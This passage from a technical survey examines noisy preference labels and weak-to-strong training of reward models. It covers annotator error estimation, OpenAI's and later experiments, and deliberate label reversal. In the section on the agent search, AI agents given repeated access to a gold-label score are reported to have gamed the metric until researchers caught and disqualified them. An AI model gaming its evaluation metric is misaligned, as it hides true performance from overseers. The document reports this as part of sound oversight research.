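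To expose shared mistakes, researchers need labels from a different source, such as experts or automatic checks, and the obvious pairs to check are those on which models contradict the gold label. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) reports such a check on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. Three senior doctoral students in language processing relabeled 50 pairs that the ten best models most often got wrong, and their majority vote matched the benchmark's label for 98 percent of the pairs. Gold errors therefore explain few of those models' failures. An ε of 0.184 would be far too high for that benchmark, so an error rate estimated on one dataset may not apply to another.

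### Pairs with no right answer

The calculations with ε assume that one response in each pair is actually better, so the gold label can be wrong. Plank (2022) objects in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* that treating differences between annotators as noise assumes such a ground truth exists.

If annotators split evenly on a pair, a single gold label is a coin toss, so any flip is equally likely to count as a correction or as harmful. Suppose 60 percent of pairs are like this, the lower end of the range for 70 percent agreement, and 90 of a student's 150 flips fall on them. On average, those 90 flips add 45 to each count. Even if the other 60 are all real corrections, expected flip precision is only 105 / 150, or 70 percent. If 140 of the 150 flips fall on evenly split pairs, the highest expected precision is 53 percent.

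The student's confidence does little to help find such pairs. *Diverging Preferences* tested a public 27-billion-parameter model on MultiPref. The model gave its preferred response an average probability of 0.76 on pairs that most annotators called a tie and 0.84 on pairs with a clear human preference.

Zhu and colleagues looked for cycles in the majority votes, in which design A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, to distinguish random disagreement from conflicting tastes. Random voting would produce a cycle for 21 percent of prompts, and they found cycles for 6 to 15 percent, depending on the criterion. They conclude that the designers didn't belong to factions with incompatible tastes. But the test can detect only divisions more complicated than two factions that each rank the designs consistently. With five designers, one of those two factions would have a majority and decide every pair,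 so there would be no cycles.

### What majority votes improve

Using the majority of three labels as gold reduces independent mistakes. If each annotator is right with probability p, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

With p = 0.816, a majority of three is right with probability 0.911, which lowers ε from 0.184 to 0.089. Researchers would then measure 96 corrections and 54 harmful flips for the first student, much closer to the true 100 and 50. A majority of five would be right about 95 percent of the time. The improvement is smaller when difficulty varies. All three cases below have about 70 percent agreement.

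| Difficulty of the pairs | Cap with one label | Cap with a majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| Equal noise on every pair | 82% | 91% |
| Normally distributed quality, as in Sun and colleagues | 78% | 84% |
| 40% unanimous, 60% coin tosses | 70% | 70% |

On coin-toss pairs, a majority vote is as random as a single label, so adding annotators doesn't raise the cap in the last row. Voting can also make shared mistakes worse. If only 40 percent of annotators would pick the better response, a majority of three picks it 35 percent of the time. Developers can reduce both problems by asking annotators a narrower question. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a benchmark of responses to images and text, used majorities of three experts and told them to focus on major errors and omissions.

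### Estimating each annotator's errors

Majority voting gives careful and careless annotators equal weight. The Dawid–Skene model (1979) instead estimates each annotator's reliability without using known correct answers. It gives each annotator a confusion matrix, a table showing how likely they are to give each answer for each possible true answer. The fitting algorithm usually starts from majority votes, estimates each annotator's matrix from them, uses the matrices to re-estimate the true answers, and repeats the last two steps until the estimates settle.

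A simpler version with one error rate per annotator shows where the information comes from. Let dᵢ = 2pᵢ − 1, where pᵢ is annotator i's accuracy. If their errors are independent, annotators 1 and 2 agree with probability (1 + d₁d₂) / 2, so their agreement reveals the product d₁d₂. One product isn't enough to find two unknowns, but three annotators provide three products:

d₁² = (d₁d₂) × (d₁d₃) / (d₂d₃)

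Suppose annotators 1 and 2 agree on 74 percent of pairs, 1 and 3 on 66 percent, and 2 and 3 on 62 percent. The products d₁d₂, d₁d₃ and d₂d₃ are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so d₁² is 0.64 and annotator 1 is right 90 percent of the time. The same method gives 80 percent for annotator 2 and 70 percent for annotator 3. The agreement rates would be the same if all three values of d were negative, so the method also needs the assumption that annotators are right more often than wrong.

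*Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), a review of these methods, explains that the full model needs annotators who label overlapping sets of items and whose errors are independent given the true answer. Recovering the matrices usually takes statistics on three annotators at a time. Pairs of annotators can be enough under stronger conditions, for instance if each possible answer has some annotator who is an expert at recognizing it. Many preference datasets have only one label per comparison, so the method can't be used on them.

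Independence is the hardest condition to meet. If three equally good annotators follow the pattern in Sun and colleagues' example, any two agree about 70 percent of the time, and the simple version estimates their accuracy at about 82 percent when it is really 78. The estimate is too high because all three tend to make mistakes on the same hard pairs. If most of the annotators share a bias, the method will rate them as reliable and count the others' correct labels as mistakes.

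Close calls also make it harder to check annotators' work. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) analyzes checks in which an expert relabels some of the annotators' pairs. When most pairs are nearly even, careful and careless annotators produce similar labels, so the expert needs many more pairs to tell them apart.

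## Experiments with weak models as the labelers

When a small model does the labeling, researchers can label any number of pairs the same way and check every flip against gold labels. But the main studies of preference data report accuracy or performance gap recovered (PGR) and leave out the figures needed to count flips. Their results still show how much students gain over their supervisors, and some show which of the supervisor's errors students tend to copy.

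### OpenAI's ChatGPT preference data

In the original weak-to-strong experiments, Burns and colleagues used 22 language classification datasets, chess puzzles, and a private mixture of the comparisons OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models. Their models were pretrained models from the GPT-4 family, and the largest had about ten million times as much pretraining computation as the smallest. On the ChatGPT comparisons, each student trained for one pass on soft labels from a weaker model.

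In the preference experiments, students usually recovered only about 10 percent of the gap between supervisor and ceiling, and almost never more than 20 percent, even when they were only a little larger than their supervisors. On the language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half. Burns and colleagues list the reason for this difference as an open question.

Part of the shortfall came from overfitting to the weak labels. The accuracy of students much larger than their supervisors often peaked before the end of the first pass. Stopping each run when its accuracy on the gold labels was highest raised PGR by about five percentage points. Nobody would have gold labels in the situation the experiment imitates, so the method isn't usable there, but the gain estimates how much harm the later training did. The estimate is biased slightly upward because it relies on the best of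 several noisy measurements.

Generative finetuning helped more. Before the preference training, Burns and colleagues trained the student to predict the text of the prompts and responses in the comparison data, without telling it which responses people preferred. They hoped this would make task-relevant features more prominent in the model. PGR rose by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, even when the ceiling model got the same extra training. With gold early stopping as well, PGR reached 30 to 40 percent. But some of the responses may have come from people or stronger models, so the student may have learned from better text than it could have written.

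Another approach, bootstrapping, uses a chain of models, each labeling data for the next larger one. It improved results on chess puzzles but not on preferences.

### Which errors students copy

Burns and colleagues also compared the students' predictions with their supervisors'. They plotted agreement over all test examples, then separately for examples the supervisor got right and examples it got wrong. Subtracting agreement from one in the separate plots gives the main rates in a flip count, which are the harmful-flip rate where the supervisor was right and the correction rate where it was wrong. For preferences, the paper shows these results only as curves, so we can't calculate exact counts, but its description narrows them down.

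Agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. Agreement covers K + E pairs and the supervisor's accuracy covers K + H, so these students kept wrong labels more often than they spoiled right ones. A student whose errors were unrelated to its supervisor's would do the opposite, like the second student in the earlier example. The students in OpenAI's experiment therefore partly imitated their supervisors' mistakes.

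Larger students copied fewer of their weak supervisors' mistakes. This surprised Burns and colleagues, because larger models are more able to imitate and the students were trained to do so. They suggest that pretrained models have trouble fitting each other's errors when data are limited. The trend was clearest on the language tasks and similar on the preference data. This trend doesn't prove that larger students were better at detecting wrong labels, since a more accurate model would contradict more wrong labels even if it ignored its supervisor.

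To test whether the type of error matters, the researchers constructed weak labels for classification tasks rather than preferences. In one test, simple classifiers answered science questions using a language model's internal features. The supervisors had only some of the features, while the student had all of them and could therefore copy any supervisor exactly. The student was barely more accurate than the supervisors. When the researchers instead flipped gold labels at random, keeping the overall accuracy the same, the student became much more accurate than its labels.

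They then randomly reversed some of the labels from one of the feature-limited supervisors. The student recovered roughly that supervisor's original accuracy, which suggests that it averaged out the random errors and learned the systematic ones.

The researchers also trained whole language models on labels with the same error rate but different kinds of error. They reversed labels on random examples, on the longest or shortest prompts, on examples where the strong ceiling was least confident, or on those where it was most confidently right. PGR varied widely between these cases. Students quickly learned the errors on the longest prompts, but with random errors their accuracy often kept improving throughout training.

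In the most extreme test, every prompt ended with a sentence stating the weak label, such as "I think this is correct," so the student could copy the label just by reading it. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002.

These results fit the account by Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), described earlier, in which a student corrects a wrong label by learning from similar examples with correct labels. Random errors leave plenty of such examples, but when all the longest prompts are mislabeled, the examples most similar to any one of them are mislabeled too. By the same reasoning, a supervisor that always favors the longer response will be hard to correct, because it makes the same mistake on similar pairs.

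### The auxiliary confidence loss

Ordinary training penalizes a student for contradicting its supervisor, even when the student is right. Burns and colleagues tried to reduce this penalty with an auxiliary confidence loss, which mixes the student's own choice into its training label. For a preference pair, the new target is:

target for A = (1 − α) × weak label for A + α × student's choice

The student's choice is 1 if it currently prefers A and 0 if it prefers B. In their experiments, α rose from zero to 0.5 (0.75 for the largest students) over the first fifth of training. They set the cutoff so that each choice made up half of every batch, which suits tasks where both answers are equally common.

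Suppose the weak label gives A a probability of 0.9, but the student gives it 0.4. Ordinary training would push the student toward 0.9. With α = 0.5 and a cutoff of 0.5, the target is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0, or 0.45, which slightly favors B. When the student prefers B, the target for A can't exceed 0.5 at α = 0.5, or 0.25 at α = 0.75. The loss on that pair therefore can't push the student to prefer A, however confident the supervisor was, although training on other pairs may still change the student's preference. The method protects corrections and harmful flips equally, so it depends on the student already making more corrections than harmful flips.

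On the language tasks, the loss raised median PGR from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent when the smallest supervisor labeled data for the largest student. The student's agreement with the supervisor fell mainly on examples the supervisor had mislabeled, so the correction rate rose more than the harmful-flip rate. The loss helped less, or did slight harm, when the two models were close in size.

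Burns and colleagues acknowledged in the announcement of their paper, without giving figures, that the method "still doesn't work on ChatGPT preference data". One possible explanation is that students trained on preferences make nearly as many harmful flips as corrections, which would be consistent with a PGR near 10 percent. The method would then achieve little, because it protects both.

### Six public preference datasets

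OpenAI's comparisons are private, so nobody outside the company can repeat that experiment exactly. Le and colleagues ran a similar one in May 2026 on public data. They used three helpfulness datasets: HelpSteer3, Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons and UltraFeedback. They also used three harmlessness datasets: Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, PKU-SafeRLHF (where the safer response is preferred) and RAIL (which applies several criteria for responsible AI). The supervisors were a one-billion-parameter Llama model and a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the students were eight-billion-parameter models from the same families.

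The table gives accuracy on test pairs from the dataset used in training, averaged over three runs. PGR is for the ordinary student.

| Dataset | Models | Supervisor | Ordinary student | With confidence loss | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | Llama | 74.03 | 75.74 | 71.91 | 79.34 | 0.32 |
| | Qwen | 75.74 | 72.68 | 73.44 | 79.23 | −0.88 |
| Anthropic helpful | Llama | 69.47 | 72.60 | 71.70 | 72.64 | 0.99 |
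| | Qwen | 71.05 | 71.50 | 72.77 | 71.31 | 1.73 |
| UltraFeedback | Llama | 74.94 | 76.68 | 75.93 | 77.31 | 0.73 |
| | Qwen | 76.97 | 76.56 | 76.79 | 77.43 | −0.89 |
| Anthropic harmless | Llama | 70.02 | 73.11 | 73.28 | 72.54 | 1.23 |
| | Qwen | 71.80 | 73.28 | 71.85 | 72.72 | 1.61 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Llama | 85.92 | 90.83 | 91.00 | 89.28 | 1.46 |
| | Qwen | 87.97 | 88.79 | 89.20 | 88.05 | 10.25 |
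| RAIL | Llama | 89.21 | 90.24 | 87.87 | 91.06 | 0.56 |
| | Qwen | 89.31 | 88.80 | 88.49 | 91.98 | −0.19 |

Ordinary students beat their supervisors in nine of the twelve cases, and all three exceptions involved Qwen models. On average, the students scored 1.2 points above their supervisors, while the ceiling scored 2.2 points above them. The ratio of these averages gives an overall PGR of 0.54, far above OpenAI's figure. The same calculation gives 0.84 for Llama and −0.16 for Qwen, so the result depends heavily on the models. The experiments also differ from OpenAI's in their data, the distance between the models and the length of training, so comparing the PGRs directly is unreliable.

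The confidence loss did better than ordinary training in six cases and worse in the other six, with an average gain of only 0.6 points. This fits OpenAI's report that the method didn't work on preferences, though the effect seems more erratic than consistently harmful.

Le and colleagues don't report agreement, so we can't recover exact flip counts. But on HelpSteer3, the ordinary Qwen student lost 3.06 points over 915 test pairs, so it must have made at least 28 harmful flips on average, and more if it also corrected some errors.

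### When the supervisor and ceiling nearly tie

The highest PGR for the confidence loss was 1,537.5 percent, for Qwen models on PKU-SafeRLHF. The student scored 1.23 points above its supervisor, and the ceiling scored 0.08 points above it. With 1,222 test pairs, those gains are about fifteen pairs and one pair.

If the ceiling had been right on two more pairs, the PGR would have been about 5. With one fewer correct pair, the ceiling would have tied with the supervisor and the PGR would have been undefined. With two fewer, the PGR would have been about −15, even though the student's accuracy would not have changed. The gap between the supervisor and ceiling was also much smaller than the variation between training runs, as in the earlier example with Anthropic's helpfulness data. Their accuracies had standard deviations of 0.48 and 0.42 points, respectively.

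Le and colleagues note this problem and include PGR mainly to allow comparison with earlier work. The gain of fifteen pairs is easier to interpret. Pooling the gains across datasets before dividing, as above, also keeps a single near-tie from having a huge influence on the average.

Ordinary students beat the ceiling in five of the twelve cases. Soft labels may have helped, since they carry information about close pairs that hard gold labels lack. The experiment doesn't test this, because the students' labels differed from the ceiling's in both source and form.

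### Testing on a different dataset

A student could beat its supervisor by learning patterns specific to one dataset, so Le and colleagues also tested every model on the other two datasets in its category, without further training. Accuracy often fell sharply. The Llama student trained on HelpSteer3 scored 75.74 percent there but only 54.42 percent on Anthropic's helpfulness pairs. The two datasets differ in many ways, including the length of their preferred responses, which average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic's data.

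Supervisors also did worse on unfamiliar data. In the same example, the supervisor fell from 74.03 to 52.96 percent, so the student stayed ahead. Across all 24 combinations of training data, test data and model family, ordinary students beat their supervisors in 22, by an average of 2.4 points, twice their average gain on familiar data.

The students still finished 6.4 points below a large model trained on gold labels from the dataset used for testing. A large model trained on gold labels from the original dataset finished 5.2 points below that same model, so we can attribute only about 1.2 points of the gap to the weak labels.

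Le and colleagues suspected that training on one dataset distorts useful features that the student already had. Their method, ANCHOR, keeps a frozen copy of the pretrained model and penalizes the student for moving too far from it:

loss = weak-label loss + λ × distance from the pretrained model

Both models produce a list of internal numbers at the last layer for every token. The distance is the average squared difference between the two models' numbers, counting only the tokens of the response. The researchers tested three values of λ on HelpSteer3 and chose 0.0001, which gave the best results. It was also the smallest of the three, so an even smaller value might work better. They discard the frozen copy after training.

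| | Ordinary student | Confidence loss | ANCHOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gain over supervisor, same dataset | 1.2 points | 0.6 points | 2.3 points |
| Average gain over supervisor, other datasets | 2.4 points | 2.5 points | 3.4 points |

Simpler limits on training closed part of this difference. With Llama models on HelpSteer3, the ordinary student gained 1.71 points, compared with 2.47 with early stopping, 2.69 with a penalty on parameter changes, and 3.57 with ANCHOR. But the Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 with ANCHOR scored 2.61 points below its supervisor on Anthropic's helpfulness pairs, which was worse than the ordinary student.

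ANCHOR doesn't try to identify wrong labels. On the HelpSteer3 test pairs, its Llama student judged about 33 more pairs correctly than the supervisor did, compared with 16 more for the ordinary student, but we can't tell whether ANCHOR's student made more corrections or fewer harmful flips.

### A search by AI agents

Le and colleagues tested a single idea across many datasets, while Wen and colleagues used nine AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 to search through many ideas on one set of preference data. In their preference task, models were trained on pairs from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 and tested on held-out pairs from the same sources and from two benchmarks, RM-Bench and RewardBench 2.

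Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents then worked for five days, a combined 800 hours, and cost about $18,000. They proposed methods, ran experiments and shared results, and their best method reached 0.97.

The agents could not see the gold labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and receive a PGR calculated from those labels. Like early stopping with gold labels, this gave them feedback that would be unavailable if people could not judge the answers. The agents also found ways to game the metric, which the researchers detected and disqualified.

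A method chosen this way might work only on the data used in the search, so the researchers tested two of the agents' methods on new tasks. According to Anthropic, the best one reached a PGR of 0.94 on judging math answers and 0.47 on judging computer code. The second reached 0.75 on math but made the student worse on code. Wen and colleagues say it failed on code because it relied on the larger model's untrained judgments, which were much weaker for code than for math.

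### Estimating and rewriting wrong labels

One of the agents' methods, which reached a PGR of 0.78, estimates which weak labels are wrong and replaces them before training. Wen and colleagues call it EM posterior, after expectation–maximization, the alternating procedure behind the Dawid–Skene method described earlier. In EM posterior, the estimated error rates vary from pair to pair.

1. The larger model, before any training on the task, says which response is better. It answers several differently worded prompts, with the responses in both orders. Each answer gives a margin, log P(A) − log P(B).
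2. The method records four features of each pair: the supervisor's confidence, the larger model's average margin, how much its margins vary, and whether they favor the same response as the weak label.
3. It uses these features to estimate how often the supervisor would choose A if A were better, and how often it would choose A if B were better. It picks the estimates that make the observed weak labels most probable.
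4. It combines these rates with the larger model's opinion, using Bayes' rule, to get a new probability that A is better. It then adjusts the probabilities, making confident ones sharper and uncertain ones softer.
5. The student trains on the new labels. Its predictions replace the untrained model's opinions, and the method re-estimates the error rates and labels. It goes through this cycle twice.

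Suppose the supervisor chooses A, and the method estimates that it would do so 70 percent of the time if A were better and 40 percent of the time if B were better. Suppose also that the untrained larger model has an average margin of −0.85, which gives A a probability of 0.30. The new probability for A is:

(0.30 × 0.70) / (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.70 × 0.40) = 0.43

The new label slightly favors B, so the method has reversed the supervisor's choice. If the margin were only −0.20, the larger model would give A a probability of 0.45, and the new probability would be 0.59, so the label would still favor A. In this example, the larger model overrules the supervisor only if its margin in favor of B exceeds log(0.70 / 0.40), or 0.56. This threshold is higher when the supervisor seems more reliable.

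This calculation assumes that the two models' errors are independent. If both models favor long answers, their agreement will make a wrong label look more reliable. The fourth feature is also a problem because it depends on the weak label whose probability the method is meant to explain. The estimated rates are therefore useful as training weights, but should not be read as measurements of how often the supervisor errs.

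Unlike ordinary training, this method makes an explicit decision about each training label, so researchers could easily compare the reversed labels with the gold labels. Wen and colleagues report the PGR, but not that comparison or how often the student agreed with its supervisor, so we can't tell how many labels the method corrected or its flip precision.

Another of the agents' methods reached 0.93 without rewriting labels this way. It searches the larger model's internal features for a direction that separates better from worse responses. When that direction contradicts a weak label, the method is much less likely to train on that pair. The two methods differ in too many other respects for this comparison to show that dropping disputed pairs is better than relabeling them.

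Wen and colleagues tested the label-rewriting method on a helpfulness dataset with Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training system. Anthropic's summary calls this method the agents' most effective, although its PGR of 0.78 was well below their best. Accuracy on held-out data rose by 0.5 points, which is within random variation. The larger model's margins were too small to correct labels, as in the example with a margin of −0.20. The model had been asked to answer only A or B, in a single token. The researchers suspect, but haven't tested, that letting it reason first could produce more useful margins.

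### Students that are confident and wrong

The confidence loss and the label-rewriting method both give the student's predictions more weight when they conflict with the supervisor's labels. This helps only if the student's confidence is a good guide to whether its predictions are correct.

In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) train the larger model to predict whether it knows the answer to a question. They have it answer questions from another dataset with known answers, then train it to distinguish the questions it got right from those it got wrong. On the new task, the larger model trains on its own answer if it estimates a chance above 0.8 that it knows the answer. Otherwise, it trains on the weak label, adjusted toward the labels of similar questions.

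They tested this on question answering with a 14-billion-parameter student. With GPT-2 as the supervisor, the results on two datasets were:

| | Science questions (SciQ) | Reading comprehension (BoolQ) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 64.70 | 64.91 |
| Ordinary student | 77.90 | 65.89 |
| Student with confidence loss | 82.20 | 62.22 |
| Selective training | 83.30 | 68.64 |
| Ceiling | 93.40 | 89.91 |

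On BoolQ, the confidence loss left the student less accurate than its supervisor, so harmful flips must have outnumbered corrections. Selective training avoided this but recovered only 15 percent of the gap. With a better supervisor, a Qwen model of 1.8 billion parameters, the confidence loss helped on BoolQ too. Lang, Huang and Li didn't test preference pairs, where it is harder to define what it means to know the answer. A student might correctly predict that it will agree with one dataset's labelers but be wrong about another's.

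Confidence can also mislead when the supervisor labels unfamiliar data. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) trained an image classifier on ordinary photographs, then had it label photographs with 19 kinds of distortion, such as noise or blur. For 11 of the 19 kinds, the larger student did worse than its supervisor. The weak labels in this experiment came from unfamiliar examples, whereas Le and colleagues changed only the test data.

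As a remedy, Jeon and colleagues train several supervisors and let the student learn how much weight to give each one. An untrained student can choose the supervisor whose labels most resemble its own first guesses, so they begin with examples on which all the supervisors agree. On the image tasks, the student usually gave the most weight to the most accurate supervisor, without seeing any gold labels.

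They also trained a seven-billion-parameter assistant on harmlessness pairs labeled by a small model that had learned only from helpfulness pairs. GPT-4o, acting as the judge, preferred the assistant's responses 61.4 percent of the time, compared with 61.5 percent when the small model had learned from harmlessness pairs. Training the small model on helpfulness pairs instead appears to have done little damage, but the assistant also had three times as many training pairs in that experiment. Using three weighted supervisors raised the win rates to 64.0 and 63.6 percent. Win rates do not show how many preferences flipped.

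Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, measured confident mistakes directly. They counted errors in which the student gave the gold response a probability below 0.25 while the supervisor gave it between 0.25 and 0.75. They call this "blind-spot deception", although the definition involves no intent to deceive. Across eight combinations of training method and dataset, such cases made up between 0.2 and 45.7 percent of the students' errors. The two highest rates, 45.7 and 16.2 percent, came from students trained by reinforcement learning on weak preferences.

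This measure overlaps with harmful flips but isn't the same. If the supervisor gives the gold response a probability of 0.55 and the student gives it 0.10, the student has made a harmful flip. If the supervisor gives it 0.45 and the student still gives it 0.10, both models rank the wrong response higher, and the student has kept the supervisor's error. Osooli and colleagues count the two cases together.

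Osooli and colleagues found that confident mistakes were more common when the student's confidence scores were more spread out, with a rank correlation of 0.93, and they propose this spread as an early warning. Much of the relationship may follow from how confident mistakes are defined, because a student whose probabilities all lie near 0.5 can't make any, however many errors it makes. The standard deviation was 0.12 in the setting with the narrowest spread and 0.30 in the one with 45.7 percent. The probabilities came from how likely each assistant was to write the two responses, not from trained reward models. Osooli and colleagues describe their results as exploratory, since they cover only eight settings.

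### Small models in place of people

Experiments with small models as supervisors allow controlled comparisons of training methods, because all the students can learn from the same weak labels and researchers can change the supervisor, the student or the errors one at a time. Researchers can also test whether a student's corrections outnumber its harmful flips, though only as reliably as the gold labels allow. These results can't be used to estimate flip precision with human labels, because people may make different errors that are easier for a large model to copy.

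Burns and colleagues expect the copying of human mistakes to be a serious problem. Language models learn from human writing, so future models will probably be very good at predicting what a person would say, including when that person is wrong. Their training text contains far fewer examples of a small language model's mistakes. The test that included the weak label in each prompt shows that a student may improve little when copying is easy. If human mistakes are easy to copy, experiments with small models as labelers will overstate the correction rate.

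Pretraining may also make these experiments too easy because the student has read many human opinions about good and bad answers, and so may already have seen something close to the gold judgment. A model could not have learned superhuman abilities from human examples. To test whether students need such examples, Burns and colleagues used an old image classifier to supervise larger vision models that had never seen class labels. The students still recovered 42 and 58 percent of the gap, but an image's correct category is usually much clearer than which of two responses is better.

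The reward model trained on Anthropic's crowd workers, discussed earlier, comes closer to the case of interest because people supplied its labels. But that test was small, and agreement with recorded preferences may be a poor measure of a reward model. Burns and colleagues suggest using third-grade children as supervisors for the strongest available models. For preferences, researchers could have non-experts compare answers to technical questions, train a reward model on those choices, and take the gold labels from experts or automatic checks. They could then get the correction and harmful-flip rates directly by reporting agreement separately for the right and wrong human labels.

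## Experiments with deliberately reversed labels

Researchers can't choose which pairs a small model labels wrongly, so in another kind of experiment they create the errors themselves. They swap the chosen and rejected responses in a known share of the training pairs from an existing preference dataset, train a model on the altered data, and test it on pairs that keep their original labels. The altered labels are used as weak labels and the originals as gold labels.

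Researchers know which labels they reversed, so they can check every flip the student makes on its training pairs and test whether a method of counting flips finds the reversed labels. These experiments can't show how a student would treat a weak judge's mistakes. Most of them reverse labels at random, while a weak judge makes systematic mistakes, some of which students copy.

### Why random reversals cancel out

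Suppose the original labels in a group of similar pairs favor the better response with probability p, and researchers reverse each label with probability ε. As Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) write in *When Human Preferences Flip*, an altered label then favors the better response with probability:

(1 − ε) × p + ε × (1 − p)

This equals 0.5 + (1 − 2ε)(p − 0.5). As long as researchers reverse fewer than half of the labels, the better response still wins most comparisons, but fewer than before. The table shows the effect for p = 0.8, with the margin a Bradley–Terry reward model would learn from unlimited data.

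| Labels reversed | Labels favoring the better response | Learned margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 1.39 |
| 10% | 74% | 1.05 |
| 20% | 68% | 0.75 |
| 30% | 62% | 0.49 |
| 40% | 56% | 0.24 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |

With 30 percent of the labels reversed, the margin shrinks by almost two-thirds but keeps its sign. A student would need at least six times as many labels to detect this smaller majority equally reliably.

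Systematic reversals don't cancel out. Take 1,000 pairs in which the original label always favors the more accurate response, which is the longer one in 700 pairs and the shorter one in 300. Researchers could reverse 300 labels at random, or reverse exactly the 300 where the shorter response is better. A student might learn either of two simple rules:

| Rule | Labels it fits, random reversals | Labels it fits, systematic reversals |
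|---|---|---|
| Prefer the more accurate response | 700 | 700 |
| Prefer the longer response | 580 | 1,000 |

When labels are reversed at random, the accuracy rule fits them better than the length rule does, and a student that learns the accuracy rule corrects all 300 errors. When the reversals are systematic, the length rule fits the labels perfectly, so a student that learns it reproduces every error.

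Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, compared random label reversals with reversals that depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference. In their simulations, the true preference depended on a weighted sum of features. They reversed 10 to 40 percent of the labels and tried seven training methods, six of them designed to tolerate wrong labels. With random reversals, the learned weights pointed about 22 degrees away from the true ones. With feature-dependent reversals, the angle was 32 to 34 degrees for every method.

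### Accuracy and confidence under random reversal

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, trained reward models with 350 million to seven billion parameters on four public preference datasets. With 30 percent of the labels reversed, the models kept between 79 and 95 percent of their peak accuracy, although the paper reports that performance is unaffected until 30 to 40 percent are reversed. Because guessing gives 50 percent accuracy, these losses are larger than they look. For example, a model that peaks at 70 percent and keeps nine-tenths of that accuracy falls to 63 percent, losing about a third of its advantage over guessing.

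As Shen and colleagues reversed more labels, the models' predicted probabilities moved toward 0.5, which matches the formula. They conclude that the reversals mostly made the models less certain without reversing their preferences. Confidence fell faster with Anthropic's data than with some of the other datasets, which they take as a sign that Anthropic's labels already contained more errors.

Some experiments replace labels with random ones, which does less damage than reversing the same number, because about half of the random labels are right. Randomizing half the labels is therefore roughly equivalent to reversing a quarter of them. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that an eight-billion-parameter model scored 84.3 percent on RewardBench with the original labels, 80.4 percent with a quarter of them randomized, and 75.7 percent with half randomized.

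Reversing half of the labels at random leaves them with no information about which response was originally preferred. *PaTaRM* (2025) found that an ordinary Bradley–Terry model trained on such labels fell to chance, while a reward model that writes out its evaluation remained much more accurate. The second model can't have learned from these labels which responses were better, so its remaining accuracy must have come from its pretraining or its evaluation instructions.

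### Margins fall faster than accuracy

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, measured margins as well as accuracy. The experiment used two reward models, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (two billion), with 160,800 training pairs and 8,552 test pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Wu estimates that reversing 16.3 percent of labels halves the average margin for DeBERTa, and reversing 32.6 percent halves it for Gemma.

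In the formula above, reversing a quarter of the labels shrinks every margin by at least half. Gemma's figure is higher, perhaps because it trained for only one pass or because the estimate comes from a curve fitted to five reversal rates.

DeBERTa's accuracy fell by 0.9 points with 10 percent of labels reversed, 2.5 points with 20 percent, 4.5 with 30 percent and 17.4 with 50 percent, where it reached chance. Wu also counted how often each model's preference differed from that of a model trained on the original labels. The accuracy loss and the disagreement rate are enough to separate the changes in each direction, using the same formulas as for corrections and harmful flips:

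| Labels reversed | Accuracy lost | Preferences changed | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11% | 6% | 5% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20% | 12% | 8% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 44% | 31% | 13% |

With 10 percent of the labels reversed, the model changed its preference on one test pair in nine, but most of those changes canceled out in the accuracy. Some of them would probably occur between any two training runs. When Wu compared against a clean model, McNemar's test detected the reversed labels in 64 percent of comparisons at 10 percent reversal and in all of them at 20 percent. Developers with an ordinary dataset have no clean model to compare against.

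A uniform loss of margin wouldn't change which response a reward model ranks first. To see whether the choices got worse, Wu had a language model write 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, took each reward model's top-ranked response, and scored it with the clean reward model. Selecting with the clean model raised the average score by 0.335, while selecting with a model trained on 50 percent reversed labels raised it by almost nothing. Because the clean model also did the scoring, these gains measure agreement with that model, not with people.

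### Easy pairs, hard pairs and length

Wu then reversed 30 percent of the labels, choosing either the pairs with the highest margins (easy) or those with the lowest (hard). Reversing the hard pairs nearly eliminated the average margin for both architectures, while reversing the easy pairs left it largely intact. DeBERTa changed its preference on 40 percent of test pairs after the hard reversals and on 23 percent after the easy ones.

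This result is surprising, because reversing a close pair should matter little. Wu suggests that reward models learn disproportionately from close pairs. But reversing an easy pair also has a strong effect in training, since the loss is highest where the model confidently predicts the opposite label. The result shows that which pairs are reversed matters as much as how many, but the reason remains unclear.

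The models also relied more on length. The Pearson correlation between a response's length and DeBERTa's score was 0.16 with the original labels, 0.22 with 10 or 20 percent reversed and 0.29 with 30 percent. At 50 percent it was 0.15, but the Spearman correlation, which uses only rank order, was 0.39. Wu sets this 0.39 beside the original 0.16, although the two measures aren't comparable. Random reversals weaken what a model learns about quality without teaching it to favor long answers, so its existing tendency to favor length has more influence on the scores.

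### Swaps that people don't notice

Wu tested whether annotators notice when their labels are reversed. Fifty online participants each compared 20 pairs of responses. After four of these choices, participants saw the response they had rejected on the next page, described as the one they had selected, and were asked to explain why it was better. They objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91 percent went unnoticed. Psychologists call this choice blindness, and an earlier experiment with photographs of faces found a similar rate.

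One participant chose an explanation of why people link Lucifer with the planet Venus. When shown the other response, which calls Lucifer a planet and the brightest object in the sky after the moon and the sun, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

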